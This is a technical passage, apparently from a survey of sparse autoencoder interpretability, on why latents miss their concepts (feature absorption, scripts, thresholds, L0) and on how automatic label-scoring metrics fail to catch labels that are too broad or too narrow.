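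Chanin and colleagues then measured how common this is. They took the words with a given letter that the probe classifies correctly and defined the absorption rate as the fraction of these that are absorbed. A word counts as absorbed if none of the main latents for the letter activate on it, and one other latent points partly along the probe's direction and has a much larger effect on the answer than any other latent.

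Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including ones for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and was more frequent in SAEs that were wider or had a lower L0. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb the feature. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

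First letters are unusually prone to absorption because a word like "short" always starts with S, and common words often have latents of their own. A passage about nerve fibres is also about brain science, but the model may represent that relationship less rigidly. Absorption could explain why Claude's brain sciences latent missed such a passage, but confirming this would require finding a more specific latent that fires there and carries the general concept.

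### The same sentence in two scripts

Some misses depend on how a text expresses the concept. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Converting between the two is mechanical, so the script can change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected. Karne ran them through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which latents fired on the last token of each sentence. To find latents that track meaning, Karne kept those that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose automatic labels described content rather than language or style. The miss rate is how often these latents failed to fire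 on another version of the same sentence:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed their concepts about four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. One labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Another, labeled "diseases and conditions", missed a sentence about infectious diseases only in Latin-script Serbian.

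Karne acknowledges that the gap between English and Serbian is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the latents were selected for firing on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. Latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53, but missed the two scripts about equally often at layer 16.

Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms a model has met most often in training. English accounts for roughly 40 to 45% of web pages, Russian for 6 to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian online is in the Latin script. The miss rates rise from English to Russian to Serbian, but with only three languages, other differences between them could also be responsible.

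The test checks only the last token, so a latent that fired on "skier" but not at the end of the sentence would be counted as missing the concept. Karne also notes that a related latent may fire instead. The model could then still represent the content, as it does in absorption.

### Tokens and firing thresholds

Changing the script also changes how the model divides words into tokens. In Karne's sentences, Serbian takes 2.26 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 1.98 in Latin, compared with 1.24 for English. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how much the two scripts' active latents overlapped.

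This suggests that longer token sequences aren't the main problem, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the tokens themselves. In an earlier paper, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), Karne reported that the two scripts have no tokens in common. This test therefore can't distinguish a latent that depends on particular tokens from one that depends on the script. The overlap figure is also an average over all layers, but the gap in miss rates is largest in the late ones.

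Splitting words into tokens can cause misses within a single language too. A word that the model splits in two may be recognisable only at its second token, as with the Arabic characters described earlier. Counting a hit when the unit fires on any token in the word avoids this false miss. Chanin and colleagues avoided it by using only single-token words.

A unit can also respond to its concept but not strongly enough to fire. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold, and any value below it becomes zero. In the layer where Karne checked this, the median firing was 1.67 times the threshold, and 11.6% of firings were within 10% of it. Karne takes this as evidence that most firings are substantial, but if an unfamiliar script reduced every response by 40%, about half the firings would fall below the threshold.

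One can recognise such cases from the unit's value before the threshold sets it to zero. If that value is just below the threshold, a slightly lower threshold would catch the instance but would probably reduce specificity. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) distinguishes two other cases in which a latent is inactive: the input may be roughly orthogonal to the latent's encoder direction, or it may push the latent's value clearly below zero.

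But a latent's value can be near zero even when its concept is present. In the derivation above, the general latent's value on "short" is exactly zero because $p$ raises it by 1 and $c$ lowers it by 1. A better sign of absorption is that the latent writes along $p$ but reads $p - c$. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this mismatch to detect absorption, although they note that it can have other causes.

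### Is the unit or the label at fault?

Any miss will disappear if we make the label narrow enough, but some of the resulting labels are more useful than others:

| Cause | What the missed cases have in common | A label without the misses |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | They belong to another subtype | "Words starting with lowercase l" |
| Absorption | Each has a more specific latent | "Words starting with S, except *short* and others" |
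| Unfamiliar form | They are in a rarer language or script | "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic" |
| Threshold | The unit's response to them is weak | "Clear cases of the concept" |

If a short, natural description fits everything the unit fires on and nothing it misses, the original label was too broad, as "starts with L" was for the lowercase latent. If an accurate label would have to list exceptions, it makes more sense to say that the unit misses part of its concept.

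It also matters whether the model represents the missed cases as instances of the concept. The ablation on "short" shows that it does in that case, even though latent 6510 misses it. The Serbian misses are harder to classify without a similar test. The wording of individual labels probably isn't the cause, because labels from two different language models gave almost the same ratio between the scripts, 1.35 and 1.36 at layer 53.

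### Reading several latents together

Combining latents works well for splitting, since the uppercase and lowercase latents together cover both kinds of L. Absorption requires many more latents, because each absorbing latent may recover only one word. For the letter N, which showed no split, no additional latent raised the classifier's F1 score by as much as 0.01.

An alternative is to add up how much every active latent contributes along the general concept's direction:

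$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot p)$$

In the derivation, the separate solution scores 1 on "short" because the general latent has an activation of 1. The absorbed solution also scores 1, because the specific latent contributes $\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2}$. This sum recovers the information, which is still in the SAE. Chanin and colleagues propose a similar calculation as a faster way to measure absorption.

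However, the calculation requires $p$, which came from training a probe on labeled words. Anyone who has that probe can apply it directly to the model's activations, and the probes outperformed the latents. The sum is therefore more useful for finding where the SAE stores a concept than for detecting the concept. For the Serbian misses, someone would first have to establish whether other latents carry the missing content.

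### Training SAEs with fewer gaps

Because absorption lowers the training loss, longer training won't remove it. Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their Matryoshka SAE has 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest of which contains the first 2,048. Each group has to rebuild the model's activations on its own, and the loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \big\| x - \hat{x}_{m} \big\|^2$$

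where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full loss has another term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent.) Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is only in the largest. If the general latent were silent on "short", the four smaller groups would all fail to rebuild $p$, so absorption would now increase the loss.

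On the first-letter test at an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs, a standard type, and needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE kept a latent for female names that had no gaps, along with separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". The drawbacks were modest. The reconstruction explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

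The nesting in Matryoshka sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can't prevent absorption when the general and specific latents are in the same group, because every reconstruction then includes both or neither. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says the method substantially reduces absorption but doesn't solve all the problems of SAEs.

Others have tried different changes to training. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to training objectives that consider each input separately, and adds a penalty that encourages an SAE to choose latents consistently across inputs. It reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of word co-occurrence in the training text, which reduced absorption in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. This fits the derivation,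 since absorption doesn't improve sparsity if the two concepts never occur together. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy of latents into the SAE.

#### Choosing L0

A higher L0 tends to reduce absorption, and an L0 that is too low can also make latents mix concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on 50 artificial concepts, of which 11 were present on average. The SAE learned the concepts correctly at an L0 of 11, but at an L0 of 5 every latent mixed in parts of other concepts. Each latent contained positive amounts of concepts that often occur with its own and negative amounts of concepts that rarely do. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" and so could miss a French poem that mentions him.

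Low reconstruction error doesn't mean the latents are correct. At an L0 of 5, the mixed latents had a lower error (2.73) than the correct ones (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead propose checking how strongly latents' directions overlap with arbitrary inputs. Most concepts are absent from any given input, so clean latents should overlap with it very little.

For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this measure pointed to an L0 of around 200, and small sets of latents also detected labeled concepts best at that level. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and those in Karne's study had an L0 of only 10 to 20, on a much larger model. A low L0 may therefore explain some of the Serbian misses.

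No single L0 is likely to suit every latent. In the first-letter experiments, F1 scores were highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200. For rare letters such as Z, they were highest at the lowest L0 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at an L0 of 750, some latents fire too readily while others still fire too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs kept more of their accuracy at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, perhaps because they can learn a separate threshold for each latent.

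## Which scores catch a label that is too broad or too narrow?

A unit that seems to miss most of its concept may have a label that is too broad. Researchers rely on automatic scores because they can't check thousands of labels by hand. But several popular scores hardly change when a label is too broad, and others hardly change when it is too narrow.

A good test case is EleutherAI's latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". It is based on an example from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who point out that the label "stop" can get a high score even though it ignores the context. We can fill in the example with invented numbers. Suppose that 1,000 of a million short passages contain the word "stop":

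| Phrase | Passages | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "don't stop" | 60 | 6 to 10 |
| "won't stop" | 40 | 2 to 5 |
| "stop" in any other context | 900 | 0 |
| No "stop" | 999,000 | 0 |

The label "stop" is too broad. All 100 of the unit's firings fit it, so its specificity is 100%, but the unit fires on only 100 of the 1,000 passages with "stop", so its sensitivity is 10%. The label "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow. The unit fires on all 60 passages that fit it, so its sensitivity is 100%, but 40 of the unit's 100 firings don't fit it, so its specificity is 60%.

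### Scoring the two labels on all the data

Most scores combine the same four counts. With TP for firings on the concept, FP for firings without it, FN for occurrences that the unit misses and TN for everything else,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP + FP} + \frac{TN}{TN + FN}\right)$$

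Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the firings that fit the label, and the silent passages that don't. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is similar but allows graded predictions. If $s$ is a judge's confidence that the unit fires on a passage, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{fires}} > s_{\text{silent}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{fires}} = s_{\text{silent}})$$

One can also compute AUC the other way round, as PRISM does, by using the unit's activation to predict the concept.

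The table below shows how the two wrong labels score on all one million passages, assuming that the judge applies them perfectly and that the unit counts as either on or off. The correct label would score 1 on every row.

| Score | "stop" | "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Balanced accuracy, or AUC for predicting firings | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| AUC for predicting the concept | 0.55 | 1.00 |
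| F1 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Correlation | 0.32 | 0.77 |

Accuracy misses both mistakes because nearly every passage lacks the word "stop". Balanced accuracy misses the broad label because 900 wrong predictions are a tiny share of 999,900 silent passages. The reversed AUC misses the narrow label for the same reason. F1, IoU and correlation catch both mistakes, but you can't tell from a low value which mistake the label makes, because all three treat specificity and sensitivity alike.

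### Simulation scoring

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a label, GPT-4 read it and predicted the neuron's activation on every token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between the predictions $\hat a_t$ and the real activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

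Correlation catches both mistakes in the table above, but simulation is expensive, so each label was tested on only ten texts: five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. For the "stop" unit, the five strongest would all contain "don't stop", which fits both wrong labels. The broad label would lose marks only if a random text contained "stop" in some other context, and the chance of that is

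$$1 - (1 - 0.0009)^5 \approx 0.45\%$$

In more than 99% of tests, then, both wrong labels would score as well as the correct one.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made the same argument about broad labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and measured how accurate the OpenAI labels were. They took 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6% of neurons. For sensitivity, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence. For specificity, they searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fit the label.

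Sensitivity averaged 64% and specificity averaged 50%. The paper calls these precision and recall, as EleutherAI does. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about Thursday.

Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. The simulation scores were all between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would weaken any correlation, but a high score clearly did not guarantee an accurate label. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing, so some of the errors may be on weak activations that hardly affect the model.

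### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes two scoring methods that cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, so a label can be tested on more texts. In detection, a judge model receives the label and a text and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge model assesses whether they fit the label.

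Each label was tested on 100 texts that activated the unit, ten from each tenth of its activations, and on 100 texts that didn't. This test catches our narrow label, because the 40 texts from the bottom four tenths all contain "won't stop" and the judge gets them all wrong. But it would usually give the broad label a perfect score, because there is only about a 9% chance that any of the 100 non-activating texts contains another use of "stop".

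Labels written from a unit's strongest examples were better at ruling out texts on which the unit did not fire, but they fitted fewer of its weak firings. Labels written from the whole activation range fitted more firings but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only the strongest firings would miss this difference.

A label that names the right token but leaves out the context tends to score higher on fuzzing than on detection, especially if the token is common. If a unit fired on "the" only in one particular context, almost any text on which it stayed silent would still contain "the", so detection would show that the label "the" was too broad. Detection would not catch the same problem with the label "stop", because the word is too rare to appear in most of the silent texts.

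#### Scores that don't depend on the label

The way researchers build a test can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units. In most of the texts where a latent fired, the strongest activation was at the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without using the label, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

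The site had not stored which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. The rule's score fell to 0.880 when the marks in the silent texts were placed randomly. The judges rarely used this shortcut in the few cases that could show whether they did. So the 0.838 may reflect real understanding of the labels, but the number alone is not enough evidence of that.

A simple check is to give the judge labels from other units. Chen did this on texts cut at random places, so that the judge could not use position to guess which token was strongest. Across 49 latents, the average correlation between one judge's simulated activations and the real ones was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels.

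### How the test texts decide the result

The same two labels can pass or fail depending on which texts the judge reads. These are the shares of correct answers we would expect from a perfect judge in a detection test:

| Firing texts | Silent texts | "stop" | "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest | None | 100% | 100% |
| 20 strongest | 20 random | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 10 from each tenth | 100 random | Almost 100% | 80% |
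| 10 from each tenth | 100 that contain "stop" | 50% | 80% |

Sampling texts from the whole activation range shows that the narrow label is too narrow. Choosing texts that contain "stop" but don't activate the unit shows that the broad label is too broad. This choice doesn't change the narrow label's score, because the unit fires on every "don't stop", so none of the texts that leave it inactive fit that label.

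#### A good score at the wrong base rate

The third row shows how a balanced test can mislead. Of the 100 silent texts, only 0.09 on average contain "stop", so about 99.9% of the test texts that fit the broad label activate the unit. In the full million passages, only 10% of the texts that fit the label do. F1 falls from nearly 1 on the balanced test to 0.18 on the full set, although the unit, the label and the judge are the same. A good formula is therefore not enough if the test has the wrong proportion of silent texts.

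In principle, we can correct for this. If the unit fires on a share $r$ of all passages, and the label fits a share $h$ of the firing passages and a share $q$ of the silent ones, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{h\,r}{h\,r + q\,(1 - r)}$$

For the broad label, $h = 1$ and $r = 0.0001$, but $q$ is hard to estimate. If none of 100 random silent texts contains "stop", $q$ could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The sensitivity could then be anything from 0.3% to 100%.

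By contrast, in a random sample of just 50 passages that contain "stop", we would expect the unit to fire on about five, which is enough to show that the label is far too broad.

Differences in base rate also make some scores hard to compare between units. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, notes that AUC does not depend on the base rate, but that average precision, which summarises precision at every threshold, is not comparable between datasets with different base rates. F1 has the same limitation as average precision.

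### Where to find hard negatives

Hard negatives for scoring a label are texts that resemble those the latent fires on but don't activate it. With "stop", we can find them by searching for the word, but few labels are so easy to turn into a search. EleutherAI instead looked for texts that activate a similar latent, meaning one whose SAE direction is close to that of the latent being tested. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 such texts per latent and reports their AUC separately from the AUC for random texts. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests labels on 20 texts that activate the latent, 10 with zero activation and 10 near misses.

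McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a score based entirely on similar latents. For a latent $f$ and a set of $k$ latents $g$ that tend to fire on the same texts, the discrimination score is

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t_f) > J(t_g)\big)$$

Here $t_f$ activates $f$ but not $g$, $t_g$ activates $g$ but not $f$, and $J$ is the judge's confidence that a text activates $f$, given $f$'s label. A label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test, but found that such labels are common. Of 722 hand-labeled latents, 101 had the label "plural nouns". That label could get a high detection score for all 101 without describing how they differ.

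Similar latents are a convenient source of test contexts, but they cover only contexts for which the SAE has a latent. If no latent responds to "please stop", this method may never test that phrase.

Hard negatives can also make a nearly correct label look bad. Suppose two of the million passages contained "can't stop" and the unit did not activate on either. The label "*stop* after *don't*, *won't* or *can't*" would fail on every hard negative of this kind, but its sensitivity would be 100 out of 102, or 98%. A test on hard negatives shows where a label fails, but it doesn't measure how often such cases occur in ordinary text.

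Random text is still a common source of negative examples. *DECODE* (2026) samples firings from four activation levels but, like Tigges and colleagues, compares them with random text. Labels that are too broad also remain common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal check in which language models turned labels into text-search patterns. About half of the labels tested had an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

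Gao and colleagues similarly avoided the need for a judge by using token patterns as labels. Checking a pattern such as "don't stop" against a large body of text takes little compute, so both kinds of error are easy to measure, but token patterns can't express abstract concepts.

### Sanity checks for scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores by making good labels worse. In the missing labels test, they unmarked a random half of the inputs marked as containing the concept, as if the label were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they marked additional random inputs until twice as many were marked, as if the label were too broad. A useful score should fall in both tests, and they required a fall of more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units.

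| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Passes both tests | F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, average precision |
| Misses labels that are too broad | Specificity alone, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top and random texts |
| Misses labels that are too narrow | Sensitivity alone, balanced accuracy and AUC for predicting the concept, difference in mean activation |
| Misses both | Accuracy, rank correlation |

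Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Take a unit that fires exactly when its concept is present, with a base rate of $b$. If we double the number of inputs marked as having the concept, balanced accuracy falls by

$$\frac{b}{2(1 - b)}$$

For a base rate of 0.1%, this is only 0.0005. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and IoU from 1 to 0.5 at any base rate. Above a base rate of about 10%, every score passed the extra labels test except specificity used alone. A score that works for common concepts may therefore fail for the rare ones that many SAE latents respond to.

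The choice of inputs can undo the benefit of a good formula. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units with known concepts, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, when they sampled inputs uniformly. Its result fell to 0.66 when they took half the sample from the inputs with the strongest activations.

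Some newer methods still use scores that fail to catch these labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that should activate a latent and five that should not, and counts the label as faithful if the first five have a higher mean activation. The narrow "stop" label would always pass. The broad label would pass if at least one of its first five texts contained "don't stop" or "won't stop". If these phrases were as common as in our invented data, that would happen 41% of the time.

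A score can pass both sanity checks and still miss errors in a label. F1 and IoU treat a unit as either on or off, so they can't test a label that assigns concepts to different levels of activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) built 80 artificial units and gave each two labels, one correct and one with the concepts for high and middle activation swapped. Methods based on yes-or-no answers or on fuzzing ranked the correct label higher for at most 22 of the 80 units. A method that compared rough levels of activation did so for 67, and the paper's own method, DAME, did so for all 80.

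### Is the label too broad, or does the unit respond to something else?

Since a single number can't identify the cause of a mismatch, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each label four scores:

- **Clarity** measures whether texts written from the label activate the unit more than random texts do. It equals $|2\,\text{AUC} - 1|$, so 0 means no difference.
- **Responsiveness** uses the same formula on real texts, which a language model has sorted into those that clearly express the concept and those that don't.
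- **Purity** measures whether the concept accounts for the strongest activations in those real texts.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

Purity is the average precision as the activation threshold falls,

$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

where $r_j$ is the share of the concept's texts above threshold $j$, and $p_j$ is the share of texts above that threshold that have the concept.

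A label that is too broad typically has low clarity but high purity. For the label "stop", clarity would be about 0.1 because most texts containing the word don't activate the unit, but purity would be high because all the unit's strongest activations fit the label. Puri and colleagues found a real example, a latent labeled "belt" that responds to having something "under one's belt". High clarity with low purity suggests that the label is too narrow or that the unit responds to several concepts. If both scores are low, the label may simply be wrong.

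This pattern can miss a narrow label if the unit fires weakly on text outside the label. The label "*stop* after *don't*" has perfect purity because all 60 of its passages activate the unit more strongly than any "won't stop" does. If both phrases activated the unit equally, purity would be about 0.6. Average precision depends on the order of the activations, so other concepts lower it only if they activate the unit at least as strongly as some of the text that fits the label.

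Puri and colleagues applied the scores to 1,000 neurons in Gemma-2-2B and 1,000 latents from an SAE on the same model:

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The latents were purer, but their labels were less useful for writing texts that activate them. Puri and colleagues attribute this to latents responding to concepts so specific that labels rarely capture them precisely. Low clarity could also mean that the unit misses many clear cases of its concept. Tian and colleagues' label-free test can help to distinguish these explanations. If texts modelled on the latent's own examples activate it but texts written from the label don't, the problem is probably the label.

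They also scored Choi and colleagues' neuron labels, many of which had high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% of labels by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity.

### Good scores from random networks

A label can be accurate without describing anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In the largest model, fuzzing AUC was similar for the trained and random versions. The difference was clearer in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

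As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. The scores fell almost to chance, so the fuzzing test responds to structure in the activations. A random network still has some structure because it represents each word consistently. An SAE can find a latent for "stop" there, and the label "stop" would be correct.

They also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Latents from random networks generally stayed limited to one or a few tokens. The choice of negatives may help hide this difference, because if the label "stop" gets a perfect score for a unit that also requires "don't", the test gives no credit for recognising context.

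*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. SAEs with directions or firing patterns tied to random values averaged 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Both studies show that a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses, unless a random baseline scores much lower. Neither shows that individual labels are wrong.

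### The minimum to report about a label

Anyone who publishes a score for a label should state the firing threshold, the specificity in each activation bin, the base rate, the source of the negatives and both error rates. They should also name the body of text, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the choice of text and examples accounts for much of the variation in automated scores. For the two "stop" labels, the minimum would be:

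| | "stop" | "*stop* after *don't*" |
|---|---|---|
| Firing threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity at activations of 2 to 5 (40 firings) | 100% | 0% |
| Specificity at activations of 6 to 10 (60 firings) | 100% | 100% |
| Base rate of the concept | 1,000 per million passages | 60 per million passages |
| Source of negatives | All 999,900 silent passages | All 999,900 silent passages |
| Firings that don't fit the label | 0% | 40% |
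| Occurrences of the concept that the unit misses | 90% | 0% |

The last row shows that "stop" is too broad. The bins show that the narrow label fails only on weaker firings, so someone could either add "won't" to it or state that it applies only to activations of 6 and above.
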